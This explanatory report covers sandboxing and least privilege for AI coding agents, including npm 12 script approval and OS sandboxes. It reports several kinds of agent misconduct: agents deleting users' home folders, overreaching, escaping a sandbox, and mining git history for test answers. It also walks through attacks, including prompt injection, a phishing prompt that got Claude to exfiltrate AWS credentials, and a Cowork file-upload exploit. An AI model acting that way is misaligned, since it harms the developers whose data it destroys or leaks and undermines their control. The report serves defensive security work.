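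GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) confirmed the release of npm 12 in July. By default, npm now skips the install scripts of every dependency that the project hasn't approved, and lists the ones it skipped. The developer can approve a package with `npm approve-scripts`, which records the decision in the project's `package.json` so that colleagues get the same setting. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that the block also covers automatic compilation of C and C++ code, which some attackers could otherwise have used to get around it. npm 12 also needs permission to fetch packages from git repositories or arbitrary web addresses.

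GitHub says attackers like install scripts because they work before anyone uses the package, but acknowledges that several popular packages need them. Running the scripts by default was convenient and nearly always harmless, but npm concluded that it should ask developers to approve the packages that need them. Agent makers face the same trade-off between convenience and security.

The new default has two gaps that matter for coding agents. First, it controls whether a script runs but doesn't limit what the script can reach, and the library's ordinary code still runs with Maya's full rights when her tests import it. Second, the list of approved packages is stored in a workspace file, so if a blocked script makes a test fail, an agent that can edit `package.json` could itself approve the script.

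Other tools restrict what code can reach. On Linux, the package manager Nix normally builds software in a sandbox that contains only the files the build has declared. The sandbox has no network access, except for downloads whose hash is known in advance. Bazel, a build tool from Google, runs many build steps in folders that contain only their declared files. Both do this largely so that builds give the same result on every machine, but it also shows that build code can work without access to a developer's home folder. *18 minutes one extension* makes a similar comparison with browsers, whose extensions must declare their permissions and can't read arbitrary files, unlike extensions in most code editors.

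### What equal risk would justify

Even if agents and packages were equally risky, a developer could consistently give both full rights or restrict both, so the comparison isn't a reason to prefer one policy over the other.

Maya would also be adding the agent's risk to the one she already takes with packages. If packages gave her a 1% chance of a serious loss each year and her agent added another 1%, her total would be about 2%. An agent that installs packages all day also increases her exposure to malicious ones.

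The argument does give developers a reason to sandbox package installers as well as agents. If Maya confines her agent but runs `npm install` in an ordinary terminal, the packages still get all her rights. She would be better protected if she ran both in the same sandbox. Restricting the agent also removes some of the older risk, because the sandbox covers the install scripts of any packages the agent installs.

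The comparison also supports full rights less clearly than it did in 2025, because npm 12 blocks install scripts until the developer approves them. Treating an agent the same way would mean blocking it until she approves it too. Defenders could fairly reply that she approves the agent by starting it, and that an approved install script also runs with full rights. But she can read an install script before approving it, which she can't do with the commands an agent has yet to write.

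## The security case for giving agents less authority than the developer

npm 12 holds back install scripts because a few of them do serious harm, even though most are safe. The case for giving coding agents less authority is similar. Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage a failure could do. The security case concentrates on the damage:

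1. Agents sometimes act against their users' wishes, through error, overreach or prompt injection.
2. The rights an agent holds set a limit on the damage it can do.
3. Those rights go far beyond what a typical task needs.
4. Better models fail less often, but they still fail.
5. Agents should therefore hold fewer rights.

### Home folders deleted by mistake

In July 2026, some Codex users running GPT-5.6 lost their home folders. OpenAI investigated a handful of reports, and its engineering lead Thibault Sottiaux said most of the deletions happened in full access mode, with both the sandbox and automatic review turned off (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the model had tried to point `$HOME`, the environment variable that holds the home folder's location, at a temporary folder, and had then deleted the home folder itself.

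Suppose Maya's agent runs `HOME=/tmp/test pytest` so that the tests save their settings in a temporary folder. The new value of `HOME` applies only to that command. If the agent then cleans up with `rm -rf "$HOME"`, the shell fills in the original value, `/home/maya`, and the command deletes her files.

According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI said that these deletions are extremely rare but shouldn't happen even in unprotected mode. The company promised more safeguards in the harness, and Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reported a fix in August. Codex's default sandbox would normally have blocked the deletion, because a home folder is outside the workspace. But some users turn the sandbox off because it interferes with their work. One user who lost about 240 GB had turned on full access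 because the sandboxed agent couldn't create files without running Python scripts, according to *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum.

Claude Code has made similar mistakes. Willison (2025) recorded a case from December 2025 in which it ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` and deleted most of the data on a user's Mac. The first three items look like ordinary project folders, but `~/` is the user's whole home folder.

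In a third case, the developer Sebastien Guillemot wanted to make deletion safer with a script that would give each of his agents its own temporary folder and clean it up afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Claude Fable wrote the script and started a second copy of itself to look for flaws. Anthropic's harness flagged the work as risky and downgraded the model to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8. While testing the script, Opus 4.8 deleted 700 GB of Guillemot's data, including a week's work. The switch may have contributed to the accident. An agent keeps the same rights when its model changes, so a developer who grants full rights because she trusts one model may end up giving them to another.

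The press reported more cases in the following weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* covers an agent that mistook a home folder for a temporary backup. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* is about junctions, which are folders that point to another location, so a program that deletes a junction's contents can destroy files elsewhere.

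These accidents show that agents can destroy a developer's files during ordinary work, without any attacker. They don't show how often this happens, because people publicise spectacular losses and nobody has published the number of sessions in which agents did the same kind of work correctly.

### Overreach and leaked credentials

Unlike an agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake, an agent that overreaches deliberately does something its user didn't ask for, usually to get the task done. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published a week before Sottiaux's statement, reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, though still at a low rate. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task and search a project's git history for the answers to a coding test.

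An agent can also expose data without destroying anything. Hegelich and colleagues relay a second-hand account of a defence contractor who connected a personal coding agent, with administrator credentials, to the Pentagon's unclassified network in late 2026. The agent ran there for two months and sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. The details call for some caution, but if the account is right, the leak required both the administrator rights and the network connection that the contractor supplied.

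### How often prompt injection succeeds

Prompt injection lets an attacker choose what goes wrong. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt them.

Newer figures come from different tests, which makes a trend hard to draw. Trajectory Labs measured an average of 0.09% against Anthropic's latest models with the classifier off, which is close to Opus 4.7's single-attempt rate. OpenAI reports a perfect score for GPT-5.6 Sol against known attacks that arrive through connectors, which link a model to outside services. On a harder set aimed at web search and function calls, Sol scored 0.910, up from 0.423 for GPT-5.1. If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, about 9% still worked.

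Even a low success rate matters if an agent faces many attacks. If each of *n* independent attacks succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 1,000 attacks at 0.1%, this is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

| Number of attacks | Chance of at least one success at 0.1% each | At 0.01% each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

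If a new model is ten times as resistant to attacks but faces ten times as many, the overall risk is about the same. If each attack has a 9% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attacks succeeds is 61%.

These calculations assume that attacks succeed or fail independently, but often they don't. Suppose all 1,000 attacks are the same planted line, which Maya's agent reads every time it runs the tests, and the model always responds to it the same way. The chance of at least one success is then 0.1%, not 63%. But if the line works once, it works 1,000 times, so the average number of successes is one in both cases. Many developers also use the same model, so an attacker who finds a line that works can try it on all of them.

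Attackers can also learn from failed attempts, though Anthropic's two figures are little evidence of this. If the single-attempt rate were 0.06%, which rounds to 0.1%, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed just under 6% of the time, close to the benchmark result. A successful attack can also have lasting effects. Anthropic warns that if planted text gets into an agent's saved memory or project instructions, the harness loads it in every new session.

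Benchmark rates can overstate Maya's risk, because every trial in a benchmark is an attack, while most of what her agent reads is harmless. Suppose it reads 50,000 files, web pages and command outputs in a year, and one in 10,000 contains an attack. She would face five attacks, with about a 0.5% chance that one succeeds. She might reasonably ignore that risk, but if 100,000 developers faced it, about 500 attacks would succeed each year. The agent's maker, who chooses the default, therefore has more reason to worry than any one user.

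Benchmarks can also understate the risk. OpenAI's scores are for attacks it already knew about. In its newer tests, an automated attacker called GPT-Red controls only one message, whereas a real attacker could plant text in a bug report, a web page and a package. OpenAI also tested whether GPT-5.6 would avoid overwriting a user's changes. Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, but within days OpenAI was investigating deleted home folders, a different kind of mistake from the one tested.

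### The February 2026 phishing exercise

Injection benchmarks leave out attacks that go through the user. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee asking "can you run this for me?", with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step told Claude to read `~/.aws/credentials`, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic then tried the same prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of them.

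This success rate is hundreds of times higher than the benchmark's because the instructions came from the user. Models and classifiers that defend against prompt injection check whether other text conflicts with what the user wants, and here none did. Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

One employee fell for the phishing email, and the figure of 24 out of 25 measures how reliably Claude followed that one prompt, not how often phishing works. The exercise took place a month before Anthropic introduced auto mode, whose classifier blocks some transfers of sensitive data. But it takes the user's messages as input, and the user had asked for this transfer, so the classifier might not have blocked it.

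Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have prevented the theft. A network limit would have blocked the upload no matter who asked for it, and a file limit would have kept the agent from reading the credentials. An approval prompt would have gone to the employee who had just been fooled. Credentials that expired within an hour would have made the theft less useful but wouldn't have prevented it.

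After the exercise, the team shared the working prompt on Slack, and somebody pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. The team then added a distinctive string of text to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### How far an agent's rights limit the damage

An agent without access to `~/payroll` can't delete it, however badly the model fails. Fixing a test doesn't require access to it, and no ordinary programming task requires permission to delete the whole home folder. Although nobody can predict everything a task will need, a developer can easily predict that a web shop's tests won't need their browser history.

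A developer's credentials let an agent act on systems beyond the laptop. The programmer Steve Yegge, quoted by Willison (2025), gave an agent access to his live systems on Google Cloud, and it "promptly wiped a production database password" and locked his network. With a read-only credential, the agent would have got an error message instead. Yegge calls running agents without permission checks "dangerous and stupid", though he enjoys giving his own more freedom to see how productive they can be.

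However, restricting an agent's rights doesn't restrict what other people do with its work. Suppose Maya's agent can write only in `~/shop`, and planted text leads it to edit a test so that it uploads `~/.aws/credentials`. The upload fails inside the agent's sandbox, but if Maya later runs the test in an ordinary terminal, it runs with all her rights. Hegelich and colleagues list related routes, including git hooks (scripts that git runs automatically) and shared files through which one agent can pass data to another with different permissions.

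Stolen data can also cause harm long after the agent has stopped. If an attacker gets Maya's cloud keys, they can use them from another country until she or her employer cancels them. Restoring her laptop from a backup wouldn't stop them. Anthropic also notes that when planted text leads an agent to send data out, the server's log records only a successful, authorized request.

An agent with few rights can still contribute to a serious loss, but the attack usually needs another step, such as Maya running the altered test. She can review the change first or run the test in the same sandbox. With full user rights, the agent can do the damage itself while she is away.

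### Whether better models make the limits unnecessary

Models are improving. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But a newer model can also be worse in some respect, as GPT-5.6's greater tendency to overreach shows. According to Anthropic, greater capability might have both effects because stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, including ways around restrictions that nobody wrote down.

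Halving the failure rate still doesn't settle how much authority an agent should have. A defender of full rights could argue that developers can safely give agents more access as failures become rarer. Anthropic partly takes this view. It now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it says it would have rejected outright a year earlier, and it argues that the downside of not using capable agents keeps growing. But it makes this access conditional on limiting the damage. In April 2026, it held back Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the possible damage too great.

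Whether an agent should have a particular right by default depends on how the time spent granting it when needed compares with the expected harm of leaving it available. Suppose Maya's agent needs her cloud keys in ten sessions a year, and she spends two minutes granting them each time, or 20 minutes a year. If her employer would need 1,000 hours to recover from a leak, and always-available keys add a 0.1% chance of a leak each year, the expected loss is one hour a year, so the keys are worth withholding. If a better model cuts that chance to 0.01%, the expected loss falls to six minutes, and withholding the keys takes more time than it saves.

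The numbers in this example are invented, but it shows that the mere possibility of failure doesn't justify every restriction. When failures are rare, a restriction is justified mainly where the possible loss is very large or the restriction barely hinders the agent's work. Blocking access to a browser profile or an unrelated client's repository meets both conditions in most sessions, since the agent rarely needs either. Restricting network access is harder to justify because agents often need it. Maya's employer may also be less willing to risk a 1,000-hour disaster than an average suggests, and its other developers' agents add to the risk.

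### Zechner's objection

Zechner thinks most of the safeguards that makers add to coding agents are "security theater". Once an agent can write and run code, he says, "it's pretty much game over". A developer could prevent data leaks by cutting off the network, but that would make the agent "mostly useless". The developer could instead allow only approved sites, but there are ways around such a list. As long as an agent can read private data, run code and use the network, blocking one kind of attack leaves others possible.

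Zechner also considers a design by Willison in which one model reads untrusted text but cannot act, and a second model acts but never sees that text. Willison admitted that "this solution is pretty bad", and Zechner adds that it is enormously complicated to build. Pi therefore "just gives in" and runs every command with the user's rights. Zechner advises anyone uncomfortable with this to run Pi in a container. Pi's makers also warn that users could mistake a partial sandbox for a real security boundary.

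Zechner is right that approved sites can leak data. Someone outside Anthropic demonstrated this with Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product for general office work that originally ran in a virtual machine. Cowork has to connect to Anthropic's servers, so they were on its list of approved sites. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The network check allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic fixed the problem by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token.

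However, the attack could reach little because, of the computer's files, the virtual machine contained only the folder the user had chosen and Claude's settings folder. The user's credentials stayed outside it. If Maya had shared only `~/shop` with an agent like this, the same attack would have exposed the web shop's source code but not her cloud keys or the payroll repository.

A developer can keep her private data away from an agent, which leaves an attacker who controls the agent much less to steal. Zechner considers only taking away the network. A container also protects the private data if she leaves her credentials and other projects out of it. His advice to use one is therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that limits on agents are theatre, unless he means only the checks inside the harness.

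He also overstates how much agents depend on an open network. In the tests by Dan and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 solved nearly every task without one. Everyday work needs more connections than those tests did, but an agent can still be useful without open internet access.

"Security theater" fits some safeguards, but tests by Hegelich and colleagues don't support treating all of them as equally weak. They tested several safeguards on 132 attacks and 120 harmless programming actions. A list of forbidden text patterns blocked 44% of the attacks. A small language model acting as a judge blocked all of them but also refused 98% of the harmless actions. A set of fixed checks on files, programs and connections blocked 94% of the attacks and refused no harmless actions. Hegelich and colleagues designed the fixed checks and assembled the test cases themselves, so other attacks might get past the checks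 more often.

### Preventing every loss and limiting the loss

A limit can be useful even if a determined attacker could get around it. The home-folder deletions are the clearest example. A simple rule against writing outside the project is enough to stop an agent from accidentally running `rm -rf` on the wrong path there, because the agent isn't looking for a gap in the sandbox. Theft is harder to prevent because the attacker may be looking for one. Overreach is between the two in difficulty, since agents sometimes look for ways around an obstacle.

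The table compares four failures under Maya's full rights and under modest limits. Under those limits, the agent can read and write only `~/shop` (apart from system programs and temporary files), has none of her personal credentials, and can connect only to approved sites.

| Failure | With Maya's full rights | With the limits |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs `rm -rf ~/` | She loses her home folder | She loses `~/shop`, apart from what is in backups or on GitHub |
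| A phishing prompt asks for her cloud keys | An attacker gets access to her employer's cloud account | The agent can't open the file |
| Planted text makes the agent upload whatever it can read to an approved site | An attacker can get the payroll repository and her keys | An attacker can get the web shop's source code |
| Planted text makes the agent put a backdoor in the shop | Customers are at risk if nobody notices it | Customers are at risk if nobody notices it |

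The limits don't help in the last row, because the agent has to be able to edit the shop to do its job, so Maya still needs someone to review the code. They help only partly in the third row, since the shop's source code still leaks and may be valuable. But she and her employer would much rather deal with that leak alone than also have leaked payroll code and an intruder in the company's cloud account.

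The worry about false trust is reasonable. If Maya believes her sandbox stops everything, she may give the agent riskier work or stop reading its changes. But she would be worse off only if her extra carelessness outweighed the protection, and Pi's makers offer no evidence that it does. Makers can also reduce the problem by describing a sandbox accurately, for instance as one that prevents writing outside the project but allows reading.

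Pi's current documentation supports nearly all of the argument for least privilege. It tells users to treat the model's commands as untrusted, and explains that safety comes from limiting what Pi can reach "if a generated action is wrong or hostile". It adds that watching the agent work, reviewing its changes, or choosing a working folder doesn't create a security boundary. It recommends giving Pi only the files and services that a task requires. The remaining disagreement is about who should set these limits, which Pi leaves to the user.

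A developer can separate an agent from herself in three main ways, which she can combine. She can give it its own user account, which keeps it out of her private files, but it still shares her operating system and network. She can give it its own environment (a container, a virtual machine or a cloud computer), which holds only what she puts there. According to Pi's documentation, running the whole agent this way is usually the strongest practical option, because if only its tools run inside, the agent and its extensions can still access her computer. She can also give it its own credentials, which have fewer permissions than hers and expire soon. For example, Cowork's virtual machine gets a limited token for each session, which Anthropic can cancel without affecting the user's login.

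## Operating-system sandboxes and what they break

In an operating-system sandbox, the agent's commands run under Maya's account and can still use the tools on her laptop, but the operating system denies them most of her rights.

When a sandboxed command tries to change a file, the kernel checks the user ID against the file's owner as usual, and also applies the sandbox's rules. Both must allow the change, so a sandbox can only take rights away. Every program the command starts inherits the same limits, just as it inherits the user ID, and can't lift them. The limits therefore apply to the script that prepares Maya's test data, even if nobody has read it.

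### Seatbelt profiles on macOS

macOS includes a sandbox called Seatbelt. According to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, Chrome and Apple's system applications rely on it too. The harness writes a set of rules, called a profile, and starts the command through a program called `sandbox-exec`, which applies them. If Maya had a Mac, a much simplified profile for her project might look like this:

```
(version 1)
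(deny default)
(allow process-exec process-fork)
(allow file-read*)
(allow file-write* (subpath "/Users/maya/shop"))
```

The second line blocks everything that the later lines don't allow. The command can start other programs, read any file that Maya's account can read, and write only in `shop`. It can't use the network, because no line allows it.

Real profiles need many more lines, since Seatbelt also controls access to system services and hardware information. A missing line can cause a failure that is hard to diagnose. The compiler for Mojo, a programming language, crashed inside Codex's sandbox before it had compiled anything. In *Mojo compiler crashes inside Codex sandbox on macOS*, Wibking traced the crash to two missing permissions to read the size of the processor's caches. Codex had no setting for such permissions, so Wibking added one in a modified copy. The change gives up almost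 no protection, because cache sizes are not sensitive information.

### Bubblewrap, seccomp and Landlock on Linux

Linux sandboxes combine several kernel features, including namespaces, which give a process its own view of part of the system. Bubblewrap is a small program that uses namespaces. Zed, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, gives the example `bwrap --ro-bind / / -- echo hello`, which runs `echo hello` with every file on the disk present but read-only. A harness can then make `~/shop` writable and put the command in a separate network namespace with no outside connection.

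Seccomp filters system calls, so it can, for instance, stop a process from creating a network socket. But the filter can't read the file names a program passes to the kernel, so it can't distinguish `~/shop` from `~/payroll`.

Landlock can make that distinction without changing the process's view of the disk. A program gives the kernel a list of folders and the kinds of access it will need in each, and the kernel refuses those kinds of access everywhere else. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes a version of Codex that used Landlock for files and seccomp for the network. OpenAI now lists bubblewrap and seccomp as the default on Linux.

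Child processes inherit all of these limits. Linux sandboxes also normally stop set-user-ID programs from gaining their owner's rights, so `sudo` doesn't work inside them.

### Restricted tokens on Windows

Windows had no ready-made equivalent. In September 2025, Codex users on Windows could either approve nearly every command, including reads, or give the agent full access. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* how OpenAI built a sandbox from other Windows features.

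The team first considered AppContainer, the sandbox built into Windows. It suits apps whose needs are known in advance, but Codex might need any compiler or package manager on the machine. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, would have separated the agent from the developer's project and tools, and it isn't available on Windows Home.

OpenAI's first prototype started each command with a write-restricted token. Windows lets a program with such a token write to a file only if both the user and at least one identity on a list attached to the token have permission. OpenAI added an invented identity called `sandbox-write` to the list and gave it permission to write in the workspace. If Maya used Windows, a sandboxed command could change files in her workspace, `shop`, but not in `payroll`, where she had permission but `sandbox-write` didn't.

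The token didn't restrict network access. Windows Firewall can't apply a rule to such an invented identity, and setting up a rule usually requires administrator rights. The prototype instead set environment variables that sent web traffic to a nonworking address. Many tools use these variables, but any program can ignore them and connect directly, so Wiesen considered the method too weak.

The current version therefore creates two local accounts during setup and runs commands under them, again with restricted tokens. The firewall blocks one of these accounts from the network. OpenAI's preferred Windows sandbox is an exception to the usual design, in which commands run under the developer's account. OpenAI keeps its older design as a fallback.

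Windows normally prevents one user from reading another's profile folder, so commands run under the new accounts would have been unable to read many of Maya's private files. But OpenAI wanted sandboxed commands to read whatever the developer could, so the setup program gives the new accounts permission to read her profile folder, which removes much of that protection.

### One test run under a typical policy

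Zed's sandbox, which is on by default, stops commands from writing outside the project, changing the `.git` folder or using the network. OpenAI's default limits for Codex are much the same.

Suppose Maya's agent runs `pytest` under such a policy on her Linux laptop. The harness starts a sandboxed shell, the shell starts `pytest`, and `pytest` starts the project's own scripts. The table shows this run with the network off, and then with a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards traffic only to approved sites. Here those sites are GitHub and PyPI, the main index of Python packages.

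| What the test run tries to do | Network off | Approved sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Load Python and the project's libraries | Works | Works |
| Save test results in `~/shop` | Works | Works |
| Delete `~/payroll` in a faulty clean-up script | Fails | Fails |
| Read `~/.aws/credentials` | Works | Works |
| Connect to the database on Maya's laptop | Fails | Fails unless she allows local connections |
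| Download a missing package from PyPI | Fails | Works |
| Send data to an unknown server | Fails | The proxy refuses or asks Maya |

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes Claude Code's version of the proxy, in which a sandboxed process can reach the internet only through a local socket connected to the proxy. The proxy checks the name of each requested site and asks the user about new ones. A tool that ignores the proxy therefore gets no connection, whereas in OpenAI's Windows prototype such a tool got an unrestricted one.

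The `.git` folder is read-only because it can contain scripts that git runs later, when the developer is working outside the sandbox. Git also has to write there to record a commit, so Maya's agent can't commit its fix without extra permission. Cursor offers a setting that allows git writes without approval, but turning it on removes this protection.

### Files that stay readable

The fourth row of the table is the weakest point in the policy. If a test prints Maya's cloud keys, the agent sends them to the model's provider with the next prompt, even with the network off. If the policy allows some sites, a program may also be able to send the keys directly to those sites.

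Codex users can exclude sensitive files, and Cursor blocks sandboxed commands from reading files on its ignore list. But Maya has to remember to exclude every sensitive file, and she gets no error if she forgets one.

Apache Magpie, the project behind *Sandbox troubleshooting*, provides a strict configuration for Claude Code that takes the opposite approach. It blocks reads of the whole home folder and then reopens the parts that tools need. A forgotten file therefore stays unreadable, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of denying access by default.

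This strictness also breaks some tools. The Python tool `uv` is often installed in the home folder, so the shell may report that it doesn't exist. Git may be unable to find the developer's name, which is stored in `~/.gitconfig`. A developer who signs commits with an SSH key has to make the public key file readable, and Apache Magpie advises allowing only that file, never the whole `~/.ssh` folder. Makers can avoid these failures by leaving reads unrestricted, but that also leaves the credential files readable.

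File rules also don't hide secrets in environment variables, which a sandboxed command inherits as any other command does. Apache Magpie handles these separately by starting Claude Code through a script that passes on only approved variables.

### What stops working

Programming tools often depend on files, services and connections outside the project. The table lists common failures and what developers usually do about them.

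| What fails | Cause | Usual workaround | Protection it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker commands | They need a service outside the sandbox | Allow the connection, or run Docker outside the sandbox | Most limits on files, since Docker can reach much of the disk |
| Package managers | Their caches are in the home folder | Make the caches writable, or run the tool outside | Protection for files that other projects share, or all limits on the tool |
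| Tools that ignore the proxy | They have no direct connection | Run them outside the sandbox, or open the network | All limits on the tool, or control over where data goes |
| Tests that start a local server | The sandbox blocks local connections | Allow local connections | Separation from other services on the laptop |
| Browser tests | The browser's own sandbox may not start inside another one | Turn off the browser's sandbox | The browser's protection against harmful pages |
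| Mobile builds | Some build tools start their own sandbox or use a cache in the home folder | Turn off the inner sandbox, or make the cache writable | The build tool's own limits, or protection for the shared cache |
| The sandbox on some Linux systems | The system restricts user namespaces | Remove the restriction | A protection for the whole laptop |
| The sandbox inside a container | The container blocks features it needs | Run the agent with full access in the container | Limits on everything else in the container |

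Docker is probably the hardest case to fix safely. The `docker` command is a client for a service that runs outside the sandbox. Unrestricted use of that service would give the agent access to much of the disk regardless of the sandbox's rules, as membership of the `docker` group does. Apache Magpie therefore neither runs Docker outside the sandbox nor opens its socket directly.

Many developers need Docker for their tests. In *How to allow Codex connection to Docker in local environment?*, a developer who had moved from Claude to Codex was surprised to lose access to Docker. In *MacOS sandbox blocking Docker socket connection*, bdoyle0182 reported that Cursor's sandbox still blocked Docker after they followed the official example. A staff member reproduced the problem and suggested temporarily allowing all network access, acknowledging that this was "broader than ideal". bdoyle0182 managed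 Cursor for a company and couldn't do that for everyone.

Apache Magpie offers a narrower solution, a gateway that runs outside the sandbox and checks each request before passing it to Docker. The gateway refuses to mount folders outside an approved list. It also refuses requests from BuildKit, which Docker commonly uses to build images, because it can't inspect BuildKit's traffic. The development tool for Apache Airflow, a large Python project, doesn't work through the gateway.

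#### Caches and proxies

Package managers keep downloads in the home folder so that several projects can share them. Even a sandbox that allows for this can break a package manager over a small detail. Cursor blocked access to all files whose names began with `.git`, to protect repositories. A user explained in *Sandbox blocks `uv run` due to .gitignore marker file in uv cache* that `uv` puts a `.gitignore` file in its cache, so `uv run python --version` failed even though it only prints a version number. Cursor's staff suggested always allowing `uv run` outside the sandbox. The user replied that `uv run` can run any code, and staff agreed that this was unsafe, so the user still had to approve every `uv` command by hand. *Antigravity sandbox blocks uv cache sentinel `.git`, causing `uv run` failures* describes almost the same fault in Google's product.

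Network tools fail in more varied ways. Git connections over SSH don't normally use a web proxy, and inside Claude Code's sandbox they may fail with an error that `github.com` can't be found. Git can usually connect over HTTPS instead, which fixes the problem without reducing protection because HTTPS traffic goes through the proxy. Maya could also push the change from her own terminal.

On a Mac, `gh` fails even when the proxy allows GitHub, because it checks website certificates through a macOS service that the Seatbelt profile hides. Apache Magpie therefore runs `gh` outside the sandbox, where it can use Maya's GitHub login without the sandbox's limits. In tests on a Mac, `gh` worked when it was the only command on the line, but adding `| head -1` to shorten the output put the whole line back in the sandbox, and `gh` failed.

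Turning on network access can allow more than the developer intends. In Codex, network access and the proxy are separate settings, and the proxy is off by default. If Maya turns on network access to download a library but leaves the proxy off, her agent's commands can connect to any public server, according to OpenAI.

#### Local servers, browsers and mobile apps

Many tests start a small web server and connect to it. Some sandboxes block programs from listening for connections, while others allow that but block the test from connecting. Claude Code has separate settings for listening and connecting. Local connections don't send data off the laptop, but allowing them may let the agent use a database or development server that accepts any connection from the same machine.

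Chrome runs web pages in its own sandbox, which may not start inside another sandbox. Developers often run browser tests with Chrome's `--no-sandbox` option, so a harmful page that takes over the browser gets the same access as the agent's other commands. This is less dangerous than using the option in an ordinary terminal because the outer sandbox still applies.

Swift's package manager, which many iPhone projects use, also starts a Seatbelt sandbox when it builds a project, and has a `--disable-sandbox` option for when that fails. Android projects usually use Gradle, which keeps its cache in the home folder, so it has the same problem as `uv`. Developers can fix either build without turning off the agent's whole sandbox.

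#### Linux systems that restrict namespaces

Bubblewrap normally needs user namespaces, which let an ordinary program set up its own isolated view of the system. Some Linux distributions, including recent versions of Ubuntu, restrict these namespaces because attackers have used them to reach flaws in the kernel and gain root access. The restriction can stop the agent's sandbox from starting.

OpenAI gives a command that turns the restriction off. This would fix Codex's sandbox, but it would also weaken a general protection by letting every other program on Maya's laptop create user namespaces. She should first install her distribution's own bubblewrap package, as OpenAI recommends, because the distribution may already exempt it from the restriction.

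Running a sandbox inside a container can cause a similar conflict. Docker may block the kernel features that Codex's sandbox needs, and OpenAI then suggests running Codex with full access and relying on the container for protection. The container protects the rest of the laptop, but a malicious project could steal anything inside it, including the developer's Codex login. In *Sandbox in Dev Container*, a developer reports that Maven, a Java build tool, couldn't write to the workspace when Cursor's sandbox ran inside a container.

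#### Errors that point the wrong way

A sandbox often produces an error that doesn't mention the sandbox. Apache Magpie lists a blocked local server that reports "address already in use", and a blocked SSH agent that causes git to report a missing private key. A developer or agent could spend a long time looking for a key that isn't missing. The agents in Boundary-Bench built laborious workarounds after errors of this kind. Magpie's configuration detects some of these messages and prints a hint beside them, a simple improvement that doesn't reduce protection.

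OpenAI's settings for its own staff show how a company might handle these problems. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a mandatory sandbox that allows local connections and access to a list of approved sites. Some common commands can also run outside the sandbox, such as `gh pr view` and `gh pr list`, which only read information. This exception is much narrower than one for all `gh` commands.

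The same settings let Codex write anywhere in `~/development`, where engineers keep their projects. If Maya kept both `shop` and `payroll` there, the sandbox wouldn't stop a faulty clean-up script in one from deleting the other. Adding only the extra folders a task needs would be nearly as convenient.

### Fewer approval prompts

Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, the best-known measurement of a coding agent's sandbox. At that rate, a session would drop from 50 prompts to eight. The agent prompts less because it can run commands freely inside the sandbox's limits. A developer doesn't need to approve each test, for example, if the test can write only in her project.

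The figure is good evidence that an agent can have both strict limits and few interruptions. It measures only interruptions, so it doesn't show how many tasks failed because of the sandbox or how much damage the sandbox prevented. Anthropic also gives no breakdown by type of work, and a developer whose tests use Docker might see a much smaller benefit.

Cursor also introduced its sandbox to reduce interruptions, but gave no figure in its announcement. It had noticed that users were permanently approving commands such as `zsh`, which starts a shell, and so giving the agent more freedom than they intended. A sandbox lets those commands run but limits what they can do.

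### A file for the compiler but not the agent

Every child process inherits the sandbox, so the sandbox's rules can't give a trusted program more access than the agent that starts it. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes this problem in a fluid-flow simulator that Roy works on with Claude Code. Some of the source files contain unpublished research. The compiler has to read them to build the program, but the agent must not read them, because their contents would then leave the machine.

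The compiler runs as a child process of the agent's shell, under the same account. If the sandbox blocks files the compiler needs, the build fails, but if it allows them, the agent's other commands can read them too. Roy examined 15 ways the contents of such files could reach the agent and compared how well Claude Code's permission rules and its sandbox protected against them.

| What covered the route | Number of routes |
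|---|---|
| Both the permission rules and the sandbox | 2 |
| The sandbox only | 7 |
| The permission rules only | 1 |
| Neither | 5 |

The sandbox covered nine of the routes, and the permission rules covered only three. Roy worked out most of these results from documentation and the behaviour of the shell and tested only two of the routes, so the counts don't measure how often an attack would succeed. They also apply to only one configuration. But the underlying problem is general, because a rule about a path doesn't specify which program may read it.

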